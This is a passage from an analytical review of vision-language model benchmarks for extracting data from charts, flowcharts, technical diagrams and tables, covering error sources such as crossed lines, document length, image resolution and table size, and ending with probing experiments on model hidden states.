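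The model received the same kind of images before and after training, so the images must have contained enough information for much better readings than it first gave. Training on whole charts alone brought the error down to 5.9%, and the exercise with single data points accounted for the last percentage point of the improvement. Part of the gain may come from familiarity, because most of the test charts are artificial and the researchers generated the training charts with the same software.

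An average error of 4.9% is still too high for many uses, as He and colleagues point out. Extracting data from real reports also remained difficult for newer models. On the 568 pages with charts in ParseBench, a value must by default be within 1% of the true one, and the best score that Garre and colleagues list for these pages in July 2026 was 65%. In an extracted table, a wrong estimate looks the same as a correct one. The financial analysts and scientists whom He and colleagues interviewed could easily check for missing rows but not for wrong numbers. They all mainly used tools in which a person marks the points by hand, chiefly because each value can then be traced to a mark on the chart.

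## Tests on flowcharts and other diagrams

A reader can use one value from a chart even if the model misread another. In a flowchart, most of the information is in the connections, and anyone who wants to run the process in software needs all of them. The model therefore has to turn the picture into a graph, which is a list of boxes (nodes) and a list of connections (edges). Each edge is an ordered pair, such as (Approve, Transfer money). A question about one box tests only a small part of this graph.

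### Two crossed arrows

Suppose a bank's flowchart for loan applications has "Send refusal" directly below "Approve" and "Transfer money" directly below "Reject", so the arrows from the decisions to their outcomes cross. A model reads every label correctly but follows the wrong line at the crossing.

| Arrows from | In the chart | In the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Approve, Reject | Approve, Reject |
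| Approve | Transfer money | Send refusal |
| Reject | Send refusal | Transfer money |
| Transfer money | Archive | Archive |
| Send refusal | Archive | Archive |

Node F1 is 1 and Edge F1 is 4/6, or 0.67. Path F1 is 0 because both routes through the chart are wrong. A bank that followed the output would pay the applicants it had rejected. The model can still correctly answer where the process starts, where it ends and how many boxes and arrows it has. A tester who asks about one arrow at random gets the right answer four times out of six. Counting arrows doesn't reveal the error, because every box still has the right number going in and out, whereas counting rows would reveal a missing row in a table.

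### Flowcharts in 2024

*FlowLearn* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on converting generated flowcharts of 3 to 10 boxes into Mermaid notation. The labels were random words such as "pythagoreanly", so a model could not guess the connections from what the labels meant.

Claude 3 Opus did best, with an F1 of 0.94 on boxes (nodes) and 0.30 on arrows (edges). GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Step-1V scored 0.68 to 0.75 on boxes and 0.14 to 0.25 on arrows. The four open models scored close to zero on arrows, partly because they misread labels and broke Mermaid's syntax. Misread labels explain some of the low arrow scores, but not Claude's, because if 94% of its labels were right, both ends of an arrow would be right about 88% of the time.

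The same test also shows that single questions are a poor measure of how well a model reads a diagram. When Pan and colleagues asked whether an arrow ran from one named box to another, the open model InternLM-XComposer2 had the highest accuracy, 67%, although its Edge F1 was 0.02. Claude 3 Opus got only 34% right.

### Knossos

The largest recent test is Knossos, which Guo and colleagues released in October 2026. A program chooses a subject, a level of difficulty and a template, then picks boxes and connections that suit the subject. In a food web, for instance, grass may lead to a rabbit and the rabbit to a fox. The program then places the boxes, routes the lines and draws the picture. The answer key comes from the same data as the picture, so it matches exactly and needs no manual annotation.

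Knossos has 19,200 diagrams in six domains, 1,200 of them for testing. They average 13 boxes and 23 edges. Each image is 900 by 630 pixels or 630 by 900, which Claude divides into about 760 squares, so shrinking the images can't explain the errors. The table gives Edge F1 for models that wrote out the whole graph in one answer.

| Domain | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food webs | 16.8% | 61.9% | 54.7% |
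| Computer networks | 43.3% | 91.0% | 51.1% |
| Workflows | 46.8% | 80.5% | 85.6% |
| Natural processes | 43.1% | 89.6% | 96.5% |
| Circuits | 30.5% | 77.0% | 56.9% |
| Map routes | 67.0% | 86.6% | 77.5% |
| Average | 41.2% | 81.1% | 70.4% |

Node F1 was 96.6% for GPT-4o, 96.8% for GPT-5.6 and 97.4% for Opus 5. GPT-4o could already identify most of the boxes, and nearly all the improvement since then has been in identifying the connections between them.

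GPT-5.6 seems to do worse in some domains because it has trouble following the lines. On 120 of the diagrams, Guo and colleagues told GPT-5.6 which boxes each connection joins and asked for five points along the line. The points were off by an average of 18 pixels in food webs and 20 in circuits, its two weakest domains, but by only 7 or 8 pixels in the other four. The number of connections doesn't explain which domains are hard. Difficult networks have 23 to 31 connections and difficult food webs only 14 to 22, yet GPT-5.6 does much better on networks.

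Opus 5's low score on networks may have a different cause, since its Node F1 there was 99.9%. Networks consist mostly of plain lines without arrowheads, and Knossos counts each line as two edges, one in each direction. A model that listed every line once would have perfect precision but 50% recall, giving an Edge F1 of 67%. But the prompt asked for both directions, and without separate figures for precision and recall, this explanation is a guess.

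GPT-5.6's Edge F1 falls from 94.4% on simple diagrams to 84.9% on medium ones and 76.8% on difficult ones. The difficult diagrams have more boxes and connections, longer lines and more crossings, so it is unclear from these scores which difference contributes most to the decline.

GPT-5.6 scored about four points lower on diagrams with parallel links, where two boxes have more than one connection between them (82.1% against 86.0%). Whether the connections were one-way or two-way made almost no difference. The model scored 86.7% on diagrams of each type and 86.2% on diagrams that mixed them. This comparison covers only map routes, which average nine boxes, and it doesn't test whether an arrow pointing left is harder to read than one pointing right.

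### Listing the boxes first

Ariadne, the method by Guo and colleagues described earlier, first lists a diagram's boxes and then predicts the connections leaving them, about three boxes at a time. One trained version of a small model lists the boxes, a second predicts the connections for each group, and a program merges the answers. On a sample of 30 diagrams, Ariadne took about five requests per diagram.

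| Model | Edge F1, whole graph at once | Edge F1, boxes first | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 81.1% | 77.1% | −4.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, not trained on Knossos | 46.1% | 49.3% | +3.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on Knossos | 80.0% | 91.6% | +11.6 |

GPT-5.6's drop is evidence against the idea that connections are less accurate simply because they come late in an answer. The drop may be because a plain line now has to appear in two separate answers, one for each end, and the model can't check one answer against the other.

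The trained model's gain is consistent with length causing errors, but extra training may explain part of it. Each diagram yields several groups of boxes, so the version that predicts connections trained for 5,960 steps. One pass over the 18,000 complete training diagrams takes only 1,125 steps at the same batch size.

GPT-4o benefited from a similar split without any training. *TopoAgent* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that asks GPT-4o about one box at a time. Without that step, recall on real diagrams fell from 50% to 37% for food webs and similar pictures, and from 57% to 45% for networks. Precision fell by at most about three points, so the split mainly helped the model overlook fewer lines. The narrower question may help by directing the model to one part of the picture rather than by shortening the answer.

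These comparisons are weak evidence that output length causes errors in diagrams. The outputs were also short. In the sample of 30 diagrams, GPT-5.6 used an average of 3,843 tokens per diagram, including the prompt, when it wrote the whole graph at once. Length could still matter for a table that takes tens of thousands of tokens to copy.

### Real diagrams

The real diagrams in the GPT-4o experiment come from TopoBench-180, which the team published in August 2026. The researchers gathered more than 6,000 images from school science materials, web searches, scientific papers and other sources. GPT-4o removed those it classified as unclear, too simple or too complex, so the test leaves out the most crowded diagrams. Two annotators then reduced the remaining 741 images to 180. Of these, 54 are "web-style" diagrams, mostly with arrows, and 126 are "network-style" diagrams, mostly with plain lines.

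In the Knossos paper, Guo and colleagues tested newer models on 162 of these diagrams. The table gives Node F1 and Edge F1.

| Model | Web-style, nodes / edges | Network-style, nodes / edges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.3% / 32.8% | 84.1% / 54.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 96.4% / 80.3% | 87.5% / 68.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.6% / 81.2% | 88.1% / 51.8% |
| Ariadne, with Qwen3-VL-8B | 92.2% / 68.6% | 79.3% / 53.2% |

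Ariadne beat GPT-5.6 by ten points on generated diagrams but trailed it by more than ten on real ones, partly because of the list of boxes it was trained to produce. When the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B supplied the list instead, Ariadne's average Edge F1 on the real diagrams rose from 60.9% to 67.3%, and with a perfect list it reached 78.2%. Wrong labels therefore account for many of the missing connections, but not all. GPT-4o also improved with a perfect list, from 33% to 50% on web-style diagrams and from 54% to 64% on network-style ones.

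The GPT-4o-based method's errors differed between the two styles. On network-style diagrams, 56% were missed connections and 3% were wrong directions. On web-style diagrams, missed and invented connections each made up about a third, and wrong directions made up 26%. GPT-4o evidently had trouble with direction, even though direction hardly affects GPT-5.6 on generated map routes.

### What generated diagrams can show

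A program can generate thousands of diagrams with an exact answer key, and a model can't have memorized diagrams that didn't exist when it was trained. The program can also draw the same graph in different ways, which helps separate the causes of errors. But scores on generated diagrams don't necessarily predict scores on real ones, even for similar subjects. GPT-5.6 scored 62% on generated food webs and 80% on real web-style diagrams, but 91% on generated network diagrams and 69% on real ones.

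Labels may explain part of the reversal. A real network diagram may have five boxes labeled "Switch", which a model has to tell apart by position. The Knossos program avoids this problem by giving repeated names different endings, such as "Server 03" and "Server West". GPT-5.6's Node F1 was 99.2% on the generated networks and 87.5% on the real ones. The real web-style diagrams have slightly fewer boxes than the generated food webs, and many come from a 2016 public collection that the models may have seen in training.

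Knossos also takes its labels from only 310 basic names, and no diagram has more than 23 boxes. The same program produced the training and test diagrams, which gives Ariadne an advantage over models not trained on that style. The 91.6% is good evidence that a small model can learn to follow such lines, but not that it can read any company's process charts.

### Software architecture

*Benchmarking and Evaluating VLMs for Software Architecture Diagram Understanding* (Ouyang, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,431 questions about 154 diagrams of software systems and databases. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 70.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 56.4% and GPT-4o mini scored 17.8%. All of these models are older than GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.

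Accuracy fell steadily as the number of elements and connections grew, even though the answers were short (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for example, averaged 17 tokens). The models never had to write out the whole diagram, so this result is better evidence than the Ariadne comparison that output length is not the main cause of the errors.

Omissions were common even in these short answers. When a question asked for names or labels, 21% of Gemini 3 Flash's answers contained only correct items but left some out. Only 1% contained all the correct items plus extra ones.

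Ouyang and colleagues then examined 200 wrong answers and wrote 15 new test cases for each of four arrow patterns that kept recurring.

| Pattern | Best model's correct answers, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Long arrows | 14 |
| Several arrows close together | 13 |
| Arrows that do not point right | 6 |
| Overlapping arrows | 5 |

The best model had serious trouble with overlapping connectors but little with length alone. Earlier arithmetic had suggested that long connectors would be hard because they run through many of the image's squares, and several weaker models did fail on them; Claude Haiku 4.5 got only two right. Fifteen cases are too few to distinguish a score of 5 from a score of 6, but the gap between 14 and 5 is unlikely to be chance.

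### Engineering drawings

*Enginuity* (Kumar, Motiyani and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 494 drawings from US military repair manuals. Most show a machine taken apart, with a thin line leading from each part to a number. The model has to list every numbered part with its name, part number and quantity. The image doesn't include the manual's parts table, so the model has to guess names from shapes. The low scores for descriptions are therefore weak evidence about how well it reads the drawings.

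Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-VL-32B each found up to 87% of the part numbers printed beside the drawings' lines. GPT-5.2 Chat found 61%, often stopping after 10 to 15 of more than 30 parts. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the 4,096-token output limit cut its lists short. But when they told the model to work through the drawing in steps and list all visible numbers first, it found 82% under the same limit. The extra steps made the answer longer, so the limit can't be the whole explanation.

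These percentages probably overstate how well the models read the drawings. If a drawing numbers its parts from 1 to 30, a model could list every number just by counting. The measure doesn't penalize extra numbers, and it gives full credit even when the model attaches the right number to the wrong part. Kumar and colleagues found these mismatches most often where the lines were dense and overlapping, like the crossed arrows in the loan flowchart.

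Circuit-board schematics appear to be even harder. In *PCBnet* (2026), general-purpose multimodal models identified about 30% of the components and fewer than 10% of the connections between pins. A specialized system recovered 84% of the connections. GPT-5.6's 77% on the generated circuits in Knossos is not comparable, because the connections in those diagrams are between whole components rather than individual pins, as in a real schematic.

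### Nested and multi-sheet diagrams

Many technical diagrams put boxes inside frames, for example to show which servers belong to a data center. Some of Ouyang and colleagues' questions test whether a model assigns each box to the right frame, which edge F1 doesn't measure. The stronger models were good at counting frames and at counting those that contain other frames, although the second count is zero for any diagram without nested frames. They did much worse at counting the boxes inside a particular frame.

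There is little evidence on how models handle diagrams that continue over several sheets. Enginuity includes some of these diagrams but doesn't test whether a model can combine their sheets. It treats "Sheet 1 of 2" and "Sheet 2 of 2" as separate drawings and links both to the same parts table. If the answer key for each sheet contains the whole table, a model loses credit for parts that appear only on the other sheet.

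Factory flowcharts often mark a jump to another page with a small labelled circle. *FlowExtract* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026) covers 35 Dutch troubleshooting charts from a Philips plant, which contain 24 of these circles. Its system detects the circles but doesn't match them between documents. Two small, older VLMs tested for comparison had trouble even within a single chart, with an Edge F1 of 0.11 for Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.02 for Pixtral-12B. A model that doesn't match the circles would lose every route between pages, even if its Edge F1 on each page were 1.

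## Controlled experiments on length, position and density

Suppose the analyst's revenue table is on page 5 of a ten-page report and a model reads Asia's figure of 268 correctly. To test whether length alone causes errors, a tester could add 40 pages of other material, leave the table unchanged on page 5 and ask again. Moving the table to page 25 would test position, and adding rows for other regions would test table size. Collected documents rarely differ in only one respect, so some researchers generate documents or alter existing tables. Their studies are better controlled, but most still change several things at once.

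### Two hundred generated reports

SynthDocBench, the test on artificial reports by Verma and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow, applies this idea to whole documents. A program writes a report of about 20,000 words on a given topic and chooses one of six layouts, such as a magazine or a dashboard. It chooses the layout at random 40% of the time, so that a topic doesn't always come with the same layout. The correct answers come from the data used to make the pictures, as with the generated diagrams in Knossos.

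The 200 reports come with 1,788 questions. About a third concern a single chart, a third need a chart and a passage of text from another section, and a third are multi-step questions that combine two to four pieces of evidence. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 100 questions and removed four as flawed. If the rest have the same error rate, about 70 flawed questions remain.

| Model | All questions | One chart | Multi-step | Chart and text |
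|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.5% | 75.9% | 78.9% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3.5-VL-122B | 65.5% | 71.3% | 69.0% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.6% | 64.2% | 61.1% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.3% | 42.5% | 45.7% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o | 38.6% | 45.7% | 36.0% | 34.2% |
| InternVL3-78B | 38.3% | 45.6% | 39.7% | 29.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.4% | 35.3% | 33.7% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.1% | 16.2% | 1.2% | 6.7% |

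All eight models date from early 2026 or before. GPT-5.4 scores surprisingly low here, 30 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and barely above the much older GPT-4o, although it was close behind Gemini at extracting tables from biomedical articles. Verma and colleagues warn that Gemini's training data may include many charts drawn with the same kind of web software, which could give it an advantage. The way the test packs pages into images may also affect the scores.

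### No results by page count

Verma and colleagues report "sharp degradation with document length" in their abstract. Neither the main text nor the appendices give accuracy by page count, so the paper has no direct evidence for this claim. In the introduction and conclusion, they instead claim that accuracy falls as the evidence gets more complex and the reasoning deeper.

Even that decline is uneven. The questions have five levels of difficulty, and no model in Verma and colleagues' results declines at every step, although they write that every model except Gemini gets steadily worse toward the hardest. GPT-5.4, for example, answers 23% of the easiest questions correctly, 50% of those on the third level and 26% of the hardest.

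Sorting the existing answers by page count would not isolate the effect of length either, because page count mostly reflects layout. The reports run from 24 to 91 pages, but each has between 17,000 and 25,000 words. The 24-page report therefore has more than 700 words per page, and the 91-page report has fewer than 280. The reports with more pages have larger or more numerous charts.

Verma and colleagues also conclude that chart reading collapses in long documents, but showing this would require testing the models on the same charts outside the documents. They instead cite ChartQA, on which several of the models score close to 90%, but which has different charts and questions. Within SynthDocBench, questions about one chart are the easiest of the three groups for six of the eight models.

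Documents of similar length can evidently produce very different results, which is another reason not to attribute the scores to length. MMLongBench-Doc, from 2024, has 1,082 questions on 135 real documents that average 47.5 pages, compared with 51 in SynthDocBench. Qwen3-VL-235B had the highest score on MMLongBench-Doc, 57.0%, among those Verma and colleagues compiled in spring 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45.1%, slightly below GPT-4o's 46.3%, but it leads GPT-4o by 34 points on SynthDocBench. The rankings of the six models with scores on both tests have a correlation of 0.66, which could easily be chance with so few models.

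### Charts at the beginning, middle and end

Language models often miss facts in the middle of long texts, a problem known since 2023 as "lost in the middle." To look for this weakness in documents, Verma and colleagues divided the 597 chart questions into three groups by the chart's position among all the charts in its report.

| Model | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
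| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | 71.7% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3.5-VL-122B | 82.0% | 63.5% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 67.4% | 57.8% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0% | 41.9% | 46.8% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 44.3% | 44.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.8% | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.4% | 13.5% | 18.8% |

Five of the eight models score lowest on the middle third. GPT-4o does equally badly in the middle and at the end, Claude does worst at the end, and InternVL3 does marginally best in the middle. The paper reports the number of models that do worst in the middle inconsistently, as five of six in the abstract, four of six in the conclusion and five of eight in the analysis. The abstract also gives 8.3 points as the steepest decline from the first third to the last, but Qwen3.5 loses 16. The mismatched figures may be left over from drafts that covered fewer models.

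Most of the differences are too small to mean much. Each third has only 176 to 237 questions, so chance alone could produce a gap of up to ten points. Qwen3.5's drop of 18.5 points from the first third to the middle is much larger than that. Claude's decline of 11.7 points and Qwen3-VL-235B's recovery of 11.5 points after the middle are only slightly larger, and with this many comparisons, one or two gaps of that size would not be surprising.

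The design also has a flaw, because the charts in the middle of a report are different from those at the beginning. If the program tends to put denser charts in the middle, or if questions about those charts more often require exact values, models would do worse on them even if position made no difference. The program could place the same chart at the beginning, middle and end of otherwise identical reports to test position properly, but Verma and colleagues don't report such a test.

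Some of the failures occurred near the start of the document. On page 8 of one report, a chart shows how long each of ten developers took to complete a task. The question was which developer needed 180 minutes, and the answer, Dev 6, is printed on the axis below the highest dot. All six models in the example replied that the document did not identify the developer. On page 5 of a report on the same subject, a chart shows 120 files in one group and 40 in the next, but Gemini read them as 200 and 50.

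### The same reports as text

Verma and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the reports as plain text, without images. Its accuracy on multi-step questions rose from 36.0% to 79.8%, while its accuracy on chart questions fell from 45.7% to 29.7%.

The gain on multi-step questions is larger than it first appears, because the text stopped after 60,000 characters, only about half of an average report. However, the text score leaves out 263 of the 1,788 questions because of errors in processing the answers. Even if all 263 were multi-step questions that GPT-4o got wrong, its accuracy would still be about 45%, nine points higher than with images. GPT-4o can evidently combine facts from different parts of a report when it has them as text, so its low score with images is more likely to come from trouble reading the pages than from trouble reasoning across them. The result doesn't show that GPT-4o can handle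 full-length reports, since it never received their second halves as text.

The chart result is less surprising, because the text doesn't include the heights of the bars. GPT-4o scores 16 points higher from images than from text. Verma and colleagues attribute a 46-point gap to visual perception, but they compare GPT-4o's 29.7% from text with Gemini's 75.9% from images, which changes the model as well as the input.

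### One page per image or ten

For three models, Verma and colleagues repeated the test with more or fewer pages per image than the usual five.

| Pages per image | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.9% | 37.4% | 25.8% |
| 2 | 47.4% | 39.6% | 28.8% |
| 5 | 72.5% | 38.6% | 31.4% |
| 10 | 79.2% | 35.4% | 31.2% |

Gemini and GPT-4o perform equally well when each image contains one page, so Gemini's large lead in the main results appears only when the pages are stacked.

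GPT-4o answered 44% of the chart questions correctly from ten-page strips and 45% from single pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better with the strips. The published image limits would suggest that the strips are harder to read. If OpenAI's service applied its usual limits for GPT-4o, a letter page in a ten-page strip would be only 158 pixels wide and 205 tall, about the size of a thumbnail. Claude would receive even smaller pages.

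Some chart questions may not require legible print. With five pages per image, GPT-4o answered 72% of trend questions correctly, almost the same as Gemini's 73%, but only 27% of questions about specific values, against Gemini's 78%. GPT-4o did not improve considerably with single pages, which suggests that blurred digits were not the main problem, although they would fit this pattern.

The models may also have received images of a different size. The paper doesn't report the sizes after the services processed them. An appendix gives the strips' typical height as about 2,400 pixels, but five letter pages at the test's resolution would be 7,920 pixels tall. Until someone logs the actual images, it is impossible to say how far shrinking explains the low scores for GPT and Claude.

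Gemini's improvement is even harder to explain. Under Google's default settings, a page in a ten-page strip gets a tenth of the visual tokens it would get as a separate image. Verma and colleagues argue that the model needs several pages together to have enough context. That could help with questions that combine evidence from several sections, but a question about one chart rarely needs another page. Gemini's accuracy on single-chart questions also rose, from 45% with single pages to 84% with ten.

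One possible explanation is that some pages never reached the model. If the system dropped every image after roughly the tenth, Gemini would see only a fifth of an average report at one page per image, but the whole report at ten pages per image. This is only a guess, since the paper mentions no such limit and GPT-4o and Claude show no sign of one. It would be easy to check whether Gemini, given one page per image, fails nearly every question about charts late in a report, as this explanation predicts.

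Resolution made less difference. When Verma and colleagues halved it from 144 to 72 dots per inch, Gemini's overall accuracy fell by four points and its accuracy on chart questions by less than one. Raising it to 216 also lowered overall accuracy by four points, a drop they attribute to image compression. But five letter-size pages at 216 dots per inch exceed the test's height limit of 7,900 pixels, so the testing software would have shrunk them to about their size at 144. The experiment therefore can't show whether sharper pages would help.

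The wording of the instructions also mattered. Under the standard prompt, the model must answer in two to four sentences and reply "Not found in the document" if the answer is missing. Without these instructions, Claude's overall accuracy rose from 31.4% to 42.2%, and its accuracy on multi-step questions rose from 33.7% to 51.5%. Verma and colleagues blame the length limit, but the standard refusal may also have made Claude more likely to give up on a question. The overall gain of 11 points is about as large as the gap between Claude's scores on early and late charts.

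### Long tables as text

A single table is easier to control than a whole report. In *Same Content, Different Representations*, Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani (2025) gave language models tables as text, so small print and image limits could not affect the results. They took tables from databases and rewrote some columns as sentences. In the analyst's table, for example, the cells for Asia might become "Asia earned 268 million in 2025." Each question came with two versions of the same content.

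Changing the format made little difference to models that read the table directly. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 45.4% to 41.9% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 52.1% to 50.8%. Systems that turn the question into a database query lost 30 to 45 points, because a query on a revenue column can't retrieve a figure written in a sentence.

The number of rows made a much larger difference. The table below shows averages across the two formats, and "long" means at least 100 rows. XiYan is a system in which GPT-4o writes a database query instead of reading the rows.

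| Model or system | Short tables | Long tables | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 28.0% | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.1% | 14.9% | 52 |
| Qwen3-235B | 46.7% | 24.2% | 22 |
| XiYan, with GPT-4o | 54.1% | 43.0% | 11 |

The newer and larger Gemini 2.5 Pro also did worse on long tables. Its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 60.8% on questions that only required looking something up in the original tables.

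The long tables in this part of the study are different tables with different questions, so this is not a controlled experiment. The long group has a slightly larger share of simple lookups, 23% against 18%, so the mix of question types doesn't explain the drop. The questions could still be harder in other ways, and XiYan's results give a rough idea of how much that matters. A database query works the same way on 50 rows as on 500, so XiYan's loss of 11 points probably reflects harder questions or more confusing columns. If these lowered GPT-4o's score by the same amount, about 14 of the 25 points it lost would come from having to read more rows. The estimate is crude, since XiYan also fails on many of the tables that contain sentences, for reasons unrelated to length.

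The same comparison makes the number of columns look less important. On the original tables, GPT-4o's accuracy fell 25 points, from 53% with up to five columns to 28% with more than 20. XiYan's fell 19 points, from 75% to 56%, so most of the decline may come from the questions rather than from reading wide rows. The group with more than 20 columns has only 89 questions.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's result probably has more than one cause. On the same long tables, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 43%, nearly three times Flash's score, although the two were much closer on short tables. Flash may have returned incomplete or unusable answers, but Zhang and colleagues don't explain the drop. The models they tested all date from 2024 and 2025.

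### The same table as text and as an image

*TABQAWORLD* (Kwok, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares giving a model tables as text and as images. Its system lets the model work through a table in steps, such as filtering and then sorting the rows, and shows it the result after each step. On WikiTableQuestions, a collection of questions about Wikipedia tables, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 71.2% when given the table as Markdown text and 81.8% when given an image. It also needed fewer steps with images, averaging 5.6 instead of 9.0.

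They attribute the gain to the way text breaks up a table's columns. In an image, the numbers in a column sit directly under one another. In a Markdown table with ten columns, nine other cells separate each number from the next, so a model that has to count or add up a column must pick out every tenth cell. If this is right, images should help more as tables get wider.

The advantage did not extend to a stronger model. GPT-5.4 scored 87.9% with Markdown and 85.9% with images. It also did slightly worse with images on two newer collections of questions, where Qwen3-VL-8B gained only three points and one point from using images. With about 200 questions per collection, differences this small could be due to chance. Kwok and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at connecting distant parts of a text.

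The study provides little evidence about what happens as tables grow. The images show at most 30 rows, and the model has to use its tools to see the rest. The standard prompt also includes the first 15 rows as text, whichever format the tester chooses, so a model in the image condition could have read many of the values without looking at the image.

### The same table with fewer visible cells

In *TableVista*, Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026) used images of tables and changed only how each table looked. They collected 3,000 questions from existing tests, rewrote many to require several steps, and drew the table for each question in ten ways. Four of the versions differ only in style, such as a web page or a spreadsheet, and GPT-5.4 scored between 71.9% and 73.6% on all four. The other versions blank out cells, split the table or imitate a bad scan or photo. The results below are for models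 that had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

| Version of the table | GPT-5.4 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 73.6% | 55.5% | 55.2% |
| Some cells blank | 84.8% | 71.3% | 75.7% |
| Split into separate blocks | 68.8% | 50.5% | 51.2% |
| Speckled, blurred, tilted or watermarked | 70.8% | 51.1% | 54.3% |
| Faded lines or warped grid | 70.4% | 54.4% | 53.3% |
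| Screenshot that includes the question | 69.4% | 57.4% | 42.2% |
| Simulated phone photo of that screenshot | 67.3% | 54.0% | 44.2% |

Blanking out cells raised the scores of all 29 models. The question and layout stayed the same, so this is the closest any of these studies comes to an experiment on density. Yang and colleagues conclude that less clutter helps a model focus on the relevant cells.

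Another explanation is that blanking cells not only makes the table less crowded but also removes wrong answers that the model could have picked. Annotators made sure that the remaining cells were still enough to answer the question. If a question asks for the difference between Europe's and Asia's revenue in 2025 and most other figures are blank, the two revenue figures, 412 and 268, stand out, and the model hardly has to search for the right row and column. Giving models the same tables as text, with the same cells blank, would help separate the two effects, because text has no visual clutter.

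Simulated scanning damage did less harm. Speckles, blur and warping lowered GPT-5.4's score by about three points, and splitting the table into blocks, which resembles a page break, lowered it by five. Some smaller models did much worse on photos. Gemma 4 26B scored 45.9% on the web version, 29.4% on the screenshot and 20.7% on the photo.

A single misread digit can make a model answer about the wrong group. One question required comparing 15.2 for men with 11.8 for women, then giving another figure for the lower group. In the simulated photo, GPT-5.4 read 11.8 as 15.8, perhaps because of the 15.2 nearby, so it chose the men and answered 16.3 instead of 22.9. Both figures are in the table, so the wrong answer would not look suspicious.

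Reasoning before answering removed most of GPT-5.4's errors, raising its average over all ten versions from 72.1% to 95.6%. It must have averaged at least 95.1% on the other nine versions, even if it scored 100% on the tables with blank cells. With reasoning, blank cells therefore gave it an advantage of at most about five points over the average of the other versions, compared with 11 points over the web version without reasoning. GPT-5.4 can evidently still read a crowded table of this size, and without reasoning it mostly lacks the chance to work through several steps.

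### Does size itself hurt?

Studies seem to disagree about how much long tables reduce accuracy. GPT-4o lost 25 points on Zhang and colleagues' long tables. In TableVista, GPT-5.4 scored only four points lower on long tables than on simple ones (68.9% against 73.0%), and none of the 29 models lost more than about five. GPT-5.4 did better on tables with complicated headers or merged cells (81.7%) than on simple ones. The questions differ between these groups, so even the four-point drop may be unrelated to length.

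Different definitions of "long" explain part of the contradiction. TableVista's 4,449 tables average 15.3 rows, or about 68,000 rows in total. Even if the 700 long tables contained all of these rows, they would average fewer than 100 rows, and their real average must be well below that. Most of these long tables would count as short in the other study. The earlier results that found little or no effect of size, on single pages and in chart extraction, also come from small tables.

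The evidence that size does little harm comes mostly from tables with fewer than 100 rows, while the evidence of serious harm comes from longer tables, so size may start to matter at around 100 rows. But the tests also used different models. GPT-4o and the Gemini 2.5 models, which did badly on long tables, are older than GPT-5.4, and none of the studies tested a 2026 model on tables with hundreds of rows.

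The task may matter as much as the model. A model copying a table can go row by row, but to answer a question it has to find the right row, and each added row is another it could pick by mistake. This could explain why fuller pages did not generally make extraction less accurate, while blank cells made questions easier. It would also explain why accuracy fell on long tables even though Zhang and colleagues chose tables that fit in the models' context windows. Going by the arithmetic, a question about one cell should stay easy until the window fills up, unless the model confuses similar rows.

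An experiment with one table and one question could settle much of this. The tester would lengthen the table from 20 rows to 100 and then 500, adding only rows that don't affect the answer, and give the model each version both as text and as images with digits of the same height. If accuracy fell equally in both formats, the cause would be difficulty finding the right row among similar ones. If it fell only with images, the cause would be difficulty seeing the table.

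## Experiments that locate the error in the process

Suppose the analyst asks how much more the company earned in Europe than in Asia in 2025. The answer is 412 − 268, or 144 million. If a model answers 126, it probably misread 268 as 286. If it answers 119, it probably took Europe's figure from the 2024 column, which is 387. If it answers 154, it may have found and read both figures correctly but subtracted them incorrectly.

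The cause of an error is rarely this clear from the wrong answer alone. To find it, some researchers examine the numbers inside a model, some test each step separately, and others do one step for the model and measure how much it improves.

### What a probe can read inside a model

Each layer of a VLM computes a new list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every square of the image and every token of the question. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that researchers train to predict one property of the picture from a single hidden state *h*. For each possible answer *y* it computes

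score of *y* = *w*<sub>*y*</sub> · *h* + *b*<sub>*y*</sub>

and picks the answer with the highest score. Training sets the weights *w* and the constants *b*. If the probe can then tell, for new diagrams, whether an arrow runs from A to B or from B to A, the hidden state must contain the arrow's direction in a form that a weighted sum can extract. A failed probe proves less, because the information may be spread over several squares or stored in a more complicated form.

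Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, applied this method to Qwen3-VL-8B. They used a program to draw diagrams of five lettered boxes with arrows between some of them, so that they could vary one property at a time. Some of their first probes scored 100% at squares containing a colored box by outputting that color without establishing whether the box was A. The researchers fixed this by adding training diagrams without a box A, for which the correct output was "absent."

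In the later layers of the image encoder, the probes could recover a box's color, its shape and the number of arrows entering or leaving it from squares close to the box. They could recover total counts from almost any square, including blank background. Probes for the properties of a connection between two boxes stayed near chance in these layers. These properties became readable only in the language part of the model, at the words of the question that name the two boxes. The language part apparently gathers information about a connection once the question specifies the boxes.

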